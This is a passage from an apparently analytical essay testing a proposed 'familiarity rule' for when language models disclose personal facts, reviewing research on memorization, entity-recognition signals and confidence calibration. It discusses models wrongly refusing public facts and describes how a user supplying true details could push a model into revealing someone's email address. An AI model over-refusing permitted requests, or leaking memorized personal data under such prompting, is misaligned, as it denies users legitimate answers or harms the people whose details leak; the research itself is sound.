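In 2019, Carlini and colleagues tested memorization by inserting artificial secrets into training data, but much of the later evidence came from duplicates already in the data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews these studies. In 2022, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. The same year, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that memorization rose more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models seldom memorized text with few duplicates. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization also increased with model size and prompt length. But heavily copied texts differ from other texts in other ways too. A licence, for example, is formulaic as well as often copied, and counting its copies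 cannot show how much each property contributes to memorization.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) separated them by assigning the number of copies at random. The researchers inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into a large collection of web text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, along with four otherwise identical models trained without the insertions. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one, and did not harm the models' general abilities.

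More copies led to stronger memory, as premise 2 predicts, but on nearly every task the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies to reach a given level of memorization than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution and conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the training set. They tested only two sizes, so they could not establish whether five times as much text requires exactly five times as many copies. They also note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times their larger set, so their copy counts should not be applied directly to commercial models.

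Timing also mattered. In six additional runs, the researchers inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. A model given the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while one given them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model given them throughout. For texts with 256 copies, memorization rose as the copies arrived, peaked after the last one, and then decayed. This fits the erosion that Eichin and colleagues measured, since nothing restores the memory of a text once it stops recurring.

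The larger models memorized more from the same number of copies. One way to measure this is to pick a text the model has seen and a similar one it has not, and check how often the seen text has the lower loss. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 means the loss always identifies the seen text. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues report these scores:

| Copies | Biographies, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Book passages, 1B model |
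| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For book passages, the larger model had the same score after 16 copies as the smaller one had after 64. The kind of text also mattered. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 16 copies of a biography left a clearer trace than 16 copies of a passage from a little-read book.

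### What the biographies show about prompts

The biographies resemble the cases the familiarity rule is meant for. Wei and colleagues invented people and gave each a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and long random identifier, all in a fixed template. They gave the models some of a person's details and asked for another. When the prompt included most of the other details, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate on biographies it had seen just 16 times, but it was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the name.

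The models also recalled some details of a biography more easily than others. They could often produce an email address from any of the prompts. They could produce the random identifier when the prompt contained the whole preceding biography, but not from a name alone, even though the identifier had occurred exactly as often as the email address. Nationality can be partly predicted from a name, so even models that had never seen the biographies sometimes got it right.

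These results qualify one of the rule's advantages, that a user cannot change the model's familiarity with a fact by making claims. If the developer measures familiarity by recall confidence, a user can raise it by supplying true details, so the model would give the most help to users who already know the most about someone. For example, a user who knows a woman's birthplace, university and birthday could raise the model's confidence in her email address above the threshold for disclosure, while a stranger who knows only her name could not.

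Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that how much training text three open models reproduced also depended on the prompt. When they prompted a model with the first 50 tokens of a training document, the longest stretch its output shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the average was 13 to 18. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as with the document openings, but most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

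Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that were reworded for each copy. When the prompt supplied every other detail and the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose the missing one from a list, its accuracy fell from 100% with exact copies to 89% with rewordings. When the prompt contained only the name, the model trained on rewordings did better than the one trained on exact copies when there were many copies. Varied wording seems to have helped it store the facts in a form it could recall from more kinds of prompt, although the smaller model could not generate the details from a name at all. This slightly favours the familiarity rule, since journalists and biographers restate a public figure's career in many ways while a leaked contact list usually spreads as an exact copy, but gossip also spreads in many wordings.

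### Near-duplicates and templates

If rewordings and near-copies also strengthen a memory, the number of exact copies understates a text's effective exposure. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial sequences of 100 tokens into books and trained an existing model further on those books. On the same 0.5-to-1.0 scale as above, but with losses adjusted for how predictable each sequence was, one copy of a sequence scored 0.59 and ten exact copies scored 0.90. Ten versions with four tokens replaced in each scored 0.87, and ten with 32 replaced in each scored 0.68. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that in later work by the group, copies with 10% of their content changed had 60 to 80% of the effect of exact copies.

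Developers commonly delete repeated text before training, but many of their methods look for exact matches of 50 tokens or more and miss copies with scattered changes. In the Pile, a widely used training set, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences also had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed. A developer who calibrated a familiarity threshold against the number of exact copies would therefore undercount the repetition of many texts.

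Near-duplicates create a worse problem when they differ only in the private information. Ten thousand pages of an online directory may share every word except the name and the number. Training on them strengthens the model's memory of the template, but each number still occurs only once. In the Hubble experiment, models trained on the invented biographies assigned a higher probability to unseen biographies in the same format than models trained on none. A whole passage could therefore get a high familiarity score because its layout is familiar, so the developer would have to measure familiarity on the digits alone.

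### Texts seen once or a few times

A single exposure usually leaves almost no detectable trace. In the table above, texts with one copy score between 0.51 and 0.54. But these are averages, and individual texts can differ greatly. Eichin and colleagues drew one of their groups from texts that a Pythia model could recite after at most five occurrences, and Carlini and colleagues had already extracted strings from GPT-2 that appeared in only one document. The phone number that appeared online once, in 2015, could be another example if the chatbot recalled it instead of looking it up.

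*Memory Dial* (2026) uses a training method with an adjustable setting, α, that amplifies memorization. On texts that occurred naturally exactly once, raising α from 0 to 0.6 lowered the loss on the second part of the text from 3.42 to 2.94. So a model can learn something from a single occurrence, although this method deliberately strengthens the effect.

Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which rare texts a model will memorize. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined redundancy, or how well the words of a text can be predicted from one another. About 79% of memorized samples in Pythia had low redundancy, which suggests that models memorize unusual text more readily. But the researchers also conclude in their abstract that more redundant content is more memorable, so the direction of the effect remains unclear. When they inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled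 tokens in the prompt, the score for memorized samples dropped by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small change in the prompt may therefore stop a model from reproducing text it would otherwise recall.

Rare texts are so numerous that memorizing even a small fraction of them could undermine the inference from strong memory back to frequent repetition. Suppose that a training set contains 1 million personal details that occur once and 1,000 that occur hundreds of times, and that the model strongly remembers 0.1% of the first group and 90% of the second. It would have 1,000 strong memories of details that occurred once and 900 of details that occurred often, so a strong memory would be slightly more likely to come from a single page. The true rates are unknown for commercial models. Earlier work cited by Eichin and colleagues found that much-repeated text dominates verbatim memorization in Pythia,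 which supports the inference. But much of what people copy is boilerplate, and the share of memories that come from repeated text could be quite different for personal details.

### Why a threshold does not carry over between models

The most direct evidence on phone numbers and email addresses comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, included such details in the data 1 to 50 times, then prompted four models with the text that had preceded each one. At ten copies, Gemma-2-2B produced 88% of the details and LLaMA-3.2-1B produced 64%, while Gemma-3-1B produced almost none and reached 62% only at 50 copies. The researchers also tested Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 details at different frequencies. Recovery rose from zero at one copy to 90% at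 ten, so the increase was not due to the high-frequency groups containing easier details.

The training method also affected how much repetition led to memorization. When Noor and colleagues limited how much any single example could change the weights, LLaMA-3.2-1B produced almost none of the details at ten copies, but Gemma-3-1B produced more at 50 copies than it had without the limit. When they also added random noise, no model produced any of the details at any number of copies, although the models became worse at other tasks. These were small models that went through the data three times, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger systems.

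Suppose a developer sets a threshold on a 1-billion-parameter model so that biographies with about 64 copies in the training data pass. If the pattern in the Hubble results holds, biographies with about 16 copies might pass the same threshold on an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger training set would raise the number of copies needed, and the developer could not tell from the score alone which effect was greater.

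The developer could recalibrate t for each new model by inserting texts with known numbers of copies, as Wei and colleagues did. That would correct the average, but timing, wording and the user's prompt would still vary from fact to fact. A phone number that appeared 50 times early in training could get the same score as one that appeared ten times near the end.

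## Whether a model can tell how familiar a fact is

A threshold is useless unless the model has a signal to compare with it. According to Premise 3, the model can detect how familiar a fact is and act on it. Researchers have found a signal inside several models that separates famous names from unknown ones almost perfectly. But models are poor at ranking obscure people by familiarity, and the signal responds to names rather than to the facts that the familiarity rule has to make decisions about.

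The word "familiar" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a user asks about a county judge. The model recognises her name if it processes the name differently from one that never occurred in its training text. It recalls a fact about her, such as her law school, if it stored that fact during training and can produce it. It is confident if it strongly favours one answer, right or wrong. It infers an answer if it has no stored record and works from clues, such as by guessing from her surname that she speaks Polish.

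A model can often do one of these without the others. It may recognise the judge's name from hundreds of court reports but recall nothing else about her, or give a wrong birthday with great confidence. Applying the rule requires estimating the requested fact's exposure, which here means how often the training text connected this judge with that law school. Recalling the fact is fairly good evidence of exposure. Recognising her name is much weaker evidence, and correctly inferring the fact is not evidence of it.

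A familiar statement also need not be true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) defines epistemic familiarity as the likelihood that a model encountered related claims or entities in training. By that definition, statements about well-known fictional characters are familiar even though they describe nothing real. The researchers could not inspect the training text, so they estimated the likelihood from how widely a story had circulated.

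### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a recognition signal inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompted the model for their listed attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They concede that a model might guess an attribute correctly, or know an entity but miss the particular attributes they tested. Their definition depends on recall, and they did not count how often each name occurred in the training text.

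To find the signal they used sparse autoencoders. As a model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, x, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

SAE(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(x)·dⱼ + b

Here dⱼ is one direction in the dictionary, aⱼ(x) is how strongly x contains it, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

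‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

The squared term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding. The other term penalizes the number of directions in use, so that each word activates only a few. People can then often tell what a direction stands for from the words that activate it.

Ferrando and colleagues scored each direction by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown entities that did. A direction active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.85. They kept the directions with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, so a direction that worked for players also had to work for songs. The best directions were in the middle layers. Gemma's "unknown" direction responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

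They then tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activations, x + αd, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The added vector was large, about twice the usual length of x. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the unmodified model refused some and answered others. With the "unknown" direction added, it refused nearly all of them. When the researchers instead removed the direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. In individual examples, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

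The experiment also showed how recognition affects recall. To answer a question about a player, later parts of the model normally attend to the name and extract the requested attribute from it. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced that attention, even for known players. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) has since made these directions a core part of a method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

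In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features, which resemble the directions above, is active whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while features for known entities suppress them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologized that it had no record of Michael Batkin when asked the same about him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

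The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name activated some known-entity features, although the model could not recall a paper of his. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model declined to answer.

This is a serious problem for the familiarity rule, because recognising a name weakens the default refusal for every question about that person, including one about the mayor's personal number. The mechanism may be more selective than these few examples suggest. The researchers had probably found only part of it, since they needed strong interventions to change the model's answers, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

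### Famous, obscure and invented names

Later experiments have repeated the main finding on other models and clarified its limits. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category contained 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names. Brzezinka measured how concentrated activity is among the units of a layer. If unit i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is pᵢ = aᵢ²/Σaⱼ², and the concentration is Σpᵢ². This is 1 if a single unit carries all the activity and 0.001 if 1,000 units share it equally.

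The study uses AUC, as in the Hubble table, to measure how well two groups of names can be told apart. The better of concentration and a related entropy measure separated famous from invented names with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every category and at every model size. It separated famous from obscure real names equally well, so the result was not just due to odd spellings.

Obscure real athletes were much harder to tell from invented ones, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.82. Even 0.70 overstates the signal, because Brzezinka picked the best layer after seeing the results. When the famous and invented labels were shuffled, the same procedure still reached about 0.70 in one run out of twenty. In the smallest model, this signal therefore barely distinguishes real lower-league athletes from invented ones. A classifier trained on the activations did better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.91, but part of that may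 reflect how the invented names were built.

The models were also much better at recognising people than at recalling facts about them. The smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recognised famous athletes almost perfectly but described none of the 42 correctly in all five attempts. The three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Under a more lenient standard, the four counts rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The errors were often invented achievements attributed to the right person.

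The models also did not act on the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of which were about obscure or invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. They therefore did not meet Premise 3, which requires a decision that depends on familiarity. A developer could still make the decision depend on the signal, either by training the model or by adding separate software that reads its activations.

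Refusals can also depend on something other than familiarity. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. They included 153 questions about obscure facts from before the model's training cutoff and 488 about later events. Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year. The model refused 147 questions, all about later events. It refused none of the questions about obscure facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that the date, not uncertainty, triggered the refusals.

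Kazei could also push Qwen3's activations so that every answer began like a refusal, but only about a third of those answers ended as one. Supplying the opening words without changing the activations worked just as well. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. In this model, the direction seems to control how an answer starts, not what the model can recall. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the answers with forced openings ended as refusals when the push was very strong, but only 30 to 40% did when it was gentler.

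### Ranking names by exposure

A threshold needs more than two categories, so it depends on how well a model can order names by how often they appeared in its training text. Measuring this requires a count of every name in that text, which the developers of most commercial models do not publish. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used the open OLMo models, whose complete training text is available. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens, which took seven days on 16 large machines.

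They drew 5,000 random entities of each of five types (people, locations, organizations, works of art and products) from Wikidata. They counted how often each entity's name and unambiguous aliases appeared in the training text, then kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common of each type, 2,000 in all. As an outside measure of popularity, they added up the views of each entity's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024.

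The researchers asked two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to judge popularity in two ways. In the first, the model rated an entity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three ratings. In the second, the model chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers took the majority of three answers. The comparisons took about 4.8 million prompts. The researchers turned them into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength s such that entity i is judged more popular than entity j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

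They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If n entities each have a position in two rankings without ties, and d is the difference between an entity's two positions, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose five people are ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by exposure, and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of them are one place off, so the squared rank differences add up to Σd² = 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

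Mozafari and colleagues found these correlations with exposure:

| Entities | Compared with exposure | All types, 7B | All types, 32B | Persons, 7B | Persons, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Wikipedia views | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| All | Ratings | 0.614 | 0.753 | 0.729 | 0.758 |
| All | Pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.837 |
| Rare | Wikipedia views | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
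| Rare | Ratings | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.082 | 0.204 |
| Rare | Pairwise choices | 0.283 | 0.308 | 0.146 | 0.137 |
| Common | Wikipedia views | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Common | Ratings | 0.302 | 0.358 | 0.480 | 0.126 |
| Common | Pairwise choices | 0.450 | 0.509 | 0.533 | 0.602 |

Much of the 32-billion-parameter model's overall figure of 0.795 comes from how the researchers chose the sample, so it supports premise 3 less strongly than it appears to. They included 200 common names and 200 rare ones and left out everything in between. A ranking that put every common name above every rare one, but ordered each group at random, would score about 0.75.

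The correlation falls to 0.308 within the rare group, and to 0.137 for people in that group. With 200 names, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would be at least 0.14 away from zero about one time in twenty, so 0.137 is hardly distinguishable from no relationship. The larger model did no better than the smaller one in pairwise choices about these people, though the correlation for its ratings reached 0.204.

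The hard privacy decisions mostly concern people the training text rarely mentions, such as tenants, patients, former employees and people who once posted to a forum. Politicians' names occur constantly, and few people object when a chatbot gives a politician's age or party. The OLMo models can distinguish rarely mentioned people from celebrities, but they can barely distinguish a person mentioned three times in the training text from one mentioned thirty times.

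The figure of 0.003 is also a problem for premise 1. Among rarely mentioned people, the number of mentions was unrelated to their Wikipedia page views, so even a perfect count of mentions would not have shown which of them the public was interested in. Page views are only one measure of publicness, and small counts are noisy, but the rule would most need mentions to match publicness in this range.

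The rule may not need a fine ranking. If the developer sets t high enough, the model withholds facts about everyone in the rare group, regardless of who among them is rarer, but it also makes more wrongful refusals. A high threshold would still treat everything about a famous person alike, because the models in this study judged the popularity of an entity, not the exposure of a fact about it. The sample also contained only people with a Wikidata entry, which most private individuals don't have.

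### Asking the model what it recognises

The simplest way to get a familiarity signal is to ask the model. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. An internal direction in the same model separated known from unknown entities well, so the model had information about familiarity that its answers left out.

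Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested models' self-reports against what the models could recall. They asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. A separate model gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the question. They preferred open questions because a model that recognises a person through one fact fails a narrow question about a different one, so narrow questions would confuse recognition with recall.

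Li and Shi then had models choose which of two entities they recognised better. The resulting order had a rank correlation of about 0.83 with the recognition rate across all 36 models. An individual model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely other models recognised a name, but at about 0 with how well that model had itself done on the entities it knew. The rankings from three companies' models correlated with one another at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that self-reports reflect a shared impression of fame. The reports were still of some use, because the models almost always chose an entity they knew over a fictional one.

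This error might be partly harmless for the familiarity rule, since general fame is more closely related to whether information is public than one model's memory is. But the rule would then rely on the model's estimate of who is famous, which doesn't show whether a particular address or diagnosis was ever public.

### What confidence measures

Recall confidence concerns the answer and not just the name. Developers usually measure it from the probabilities of the words in the answer, from agreement between repeated answers, or from the model's own statement of how confident it is. All three measures are somewhat useful for detecting errors but can mislead.

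In Kazei's test, Qwen3 gave an average probability of about 0.90 to the words in its correct answers and about 0.86 to the words in its other answers, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Refusals also scored high, because the model writes a standard apology very fluently.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why a model's errors can look like recalled facts. They put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject of the question and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is applying a real association between him and the city to the wrong question.

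Llama 3 gave 1,406 wrong answers based on such associations and 7,381 without them. Methods for detecting errors had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the answers without an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the answers with one. After training to refuse, the model refused 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

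Associated errors were also most common for popular subjects. They made up 1% of answers about the group with the fewest Wikipedia views and 14% of answers about the group with the most. A model that disclosed whatever it appeared to recall would disclose many of these errors. For example, if a defence lawyer's name appears in hundreds of articles about fraud trials, a model could state that the lawyer was convicted of fraud, and the statement would have the same internal signs as a genuine memory.

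Models can also err toward popular answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. When ChatGPT was wrong, about 40 to 70% of its answers named something more popular than the correct answer, such as a better-known director. In 20 to 40% of its errors, the wrong answer appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer did.

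For films and songs, confidence in wrong answers rose with how often the answer and the subject appeared together. In ChatGPT's answers about songs, the rank correlation was 0.656 after the researchers controlled for other kinds of popularity. The effect disappeared for basketball players, whose names rarely appear next to any city. It did not weaken between the 7 and 32 billion parameter models in the Qwen2.5 family. Confidence therefore partly measures how common an answer is, which differs from how often the training text connected it with the person in question.

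A model's stated confidence can be worse than chance at identifying its correct answers. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. The AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance, so the models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers. Confidence was highest for plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Reversing the score could fail on a different mix of questions, because the result depends on the mix.

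Mason and Anand got better results from the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is a sum over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when the model gives a single token a probability of 1. Entropy reached an AUC of 0.757, which makes it useful for deciding which answers to check. But it failed for references to scholarly work, where models produced invented citations with more certainty than real ones. Contact details such as phone numbers and addresses also have a fixed format, so it would be risky to assume that entropy works for them.

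### Evidence for better calibration

There is also good evidence that a model's confidence can indicate whether its answer is correct. Li and Shi cite a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that models' confidence in their own answers was well calibrated across large sets of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Later work found that models stop being well calibrated near the limits of their knowledge, which is where facts about obscure people fall.

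Brzezinka also sampled five answers per athlete and measured how much their meanings differed. This measure was worse than the internal signal at separating famous athletes from invented ones, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.83, but better at separating correct answers from invented ones, reaching 0.87 in the largest model. Detecting whether a model recognizes an athlete and detecting whether its answer is correct seem to need different measurements.

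Training may also improve the signal. Kazei found that activations in Llama 3.2 3B predicted correct answers on two standard quiz collections 21 to 25 percentage points better than the wording of the question did. That was about two to six times the advantage in Qwen3. Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no mention of such a stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, so it may explain Llama's larger advantage, though this isn't proven.

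Ni and colleagues report the largest improvement. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 50 are correct, that group has a gap of 0.30. Adding information about popularity cut the average error from 0.356 to 0.050 across six models and three datasets. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

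However, the popularity information came from Wikidata and counts of Wikipedia articles rather than from the model. A developer who can look up how many articles mention a person together with an address has better evidence of how public the address is than the model's familiarity could provide. Ni and colleagues also had the models estimate popularity themselves, and call these estimates a reasonable alternative to the outside counts.

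Even with better calibration, a model's confidence would measure how likely an answer is to be correct, not how public the information is. A perfectly calibrated model that had memorized a leaked phone number would rightly be very confident about that number.

### Memory and inference about ordinary people

Most of this research uses celebrities, films and quiz questions. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) came closer to the cases that matter for privacy in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* They compared what eight models produced for 100 famous people and 100 invented ones, then let 303 EU residents test GPT-4o on their own names.

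The prompts were short sentences about 50 attributes, such as a person's residence, and gave only the first two characters of the final word, which the model had to complete. In some prompts these characters came from the correct answer, and in others they were random. A value's association strength depended on how often the model produced it and with what probability. A separate confidence score measured how far one value dominated the alternatives.

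In most of the eight models, confidence was clearly higher for famous people than for invented ones. It was still a poor guide to accuracy for some attributes. Models often repeated "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for phone numbers. For the websites where a person has an account, average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of the values were correct.

Each of the 303 participants chose three attributes and judged GPT-4o's answers. For 11 of the 50 attributes, GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time. It got sex or gender right for 94% of the people who chose it, sexual orientation for about 83%, and eye and hair colour for more than 70%. Some of these 11 results are based on very few people; only three participants asked about awards. GPT-4o got about 4% of birth dates right and none of the four phone numbers.

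This pattern suggests that much of the success came from inference. GPT-4o did best on attributes with few possible values or a strong link to names, and worst on those that were hard to guess. It was right 50% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28% for those who did not. Its answers were slightly less accurate for people with rare names than for people with common ones, although a rare name should make stored facts about an individual easier to pick out.

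Memory may have contributed too. Accuracy was 61% for details that participants had seen or put online and 32% for others. Staufer and Morehouse also found that GPT-4o often identified less common traits, such as blue eyes, so it was not just giving the most common answer for everyone. But the prompts may have helped, since a model can complete an eye colour beginning with "bl" without any information about the person. The researchers corrected for such effects by comparing the results with sentences about an unnamed person. However, they call their analysis of less common traits exploratory and cannot rule out that the model inferred traits from names.

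A rule based on recall confidence could treat inferences, such as a nationality guessed from a surname, as memories and let the model disclose them. If the model guessed a woman's sexual orientation from her name and disclosed it, the user could not tell the guess from a public fact. A correct guess could reveal something she had told only a few people, and a wrong one could start a rumour.

### False fame in human memory

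People also mistake familiarity for fame. The psychologist Larry Jacoby and colleagues demonstrated this in 1989 with a list of made-up names such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Participants read the names aloud, and the researchers told them that none were famous. Later the participants saw those names again, mixed with new made-up names and the names of moderately famous people, and had to decide who was famous.

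When the test came straight after the reading, participants were less likely to call the old made-up names famous than the new ones, because they remembered the list and knew that nobody on it was famous. When the test came a day later, they called the old names famous more often than the new ones. The old names still seemed familiar, but the participants had forgotten why, and fame was a plausible explanation.

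Under the familiarity rule, a model infers that someone is publicly known because their name feels familiar, as the participants did. This is only an analogy, since a model's weights and a person's memory work differently. But participants in the immediate test avoided the mistake because they remembered where they had seen the name, and a model usually can't recall where it saw something. A model that encountered a leaked contact list late in training is like the participants tested a day later, who felt they ought to know who Sebastian Weisdorf was.

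## Public facts the model hardly knows

Jacoby's participants mistook familiar names for famous ones. The familiarity rule can also make the opposite error, treating a public fact as private because few pages mention it. Suppose a user asks who chaired a township's zoning board in 1998. The township put the minutes online, but only two or three pages in the training text gave the name. The model's familiarity with the name falls below the threshold t, so the model withholds it.

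Whether that refusal harms the user depends on what the model would have answered without the rule. If it never learned the name and its answer would have made that clear, the user loses nothing. If it would have given a plausible wrong name, the refusal helps the user by preventing an error, though it doesn't protect the chair's privacy. The refusal does harm when the model would have given the correct name despite being only weakly familiar with it, because the user loses a correct, public answer and nobody gains any privacy.

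Some tests already reward models for saying they don't know, for reasons of accuracy alone. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models this way. A response can earn three points for three correct facts, one point for an admission of ignorance, and none for a description that doesn't fit the subject.

A refusal on privacy grounds also misinforms the user by implying that the model has the name and that the name is sensitive. If the model never learned the name, or would have guessed wrong, both implications are false, and a user who believes them may not look in the minutes. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates refusals where a model cannot do what the user asks from those where it should not. The familiarity rule produces both kinds from one score, so the model can't use that score to choose the right explanation. The model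 would be more accurate if it told the user that it doesn't know the fact well enough to answer.

### Recall by popularity

Two studies from 2023 first documented how poorly models recall obscure facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned its subject. Mallen and colleagues built a set of questions called PopQA and found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular subjects. Newer models know much more, but they still recall popular subjects better than obscure ones.

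*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions grouped into seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly overall and Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5%, but the best models answered only about 22 to 28% correctly in the most obscure tier. Li sorted the questions by which reference models could answer them, so some of that decline results from the sorting. Citation counts are a more independent measure of obscurity. On average, 140 models recognized 7% of computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations, compared with 59% of those with at least 10,000.

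Even famous subjects have obscure facts. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's test, models answered 73% of the questions about names correctly but only 47% of those about founding or opening years. A bridge may appear on thousands of pages, few of which give the year it opened. Models also gave wrong answers to questions about years 37 to 47% of the time, because almost any four-digit number looks plausible.

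Depending on the model, staying silent about obscure subjects can withhold more correct statements than errors. *Beyond Questions* (2026) describes a test on 600 Wikidata entities, grouped by popularity, which was measured by how many statements Wikidata holds about each. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the expected facts about the least popular group and 47% of those about the most popular, but 69% of its statements about the least popular group were correct, against 62% for the most popular. Withholding everything about the least popular entities would suppress 69 correct statements for every 31 errors it prevented. For DeepSeek V3.2, only 37% of the statements about the least popular group were correct, so silence would withhold more errors than correct statements.

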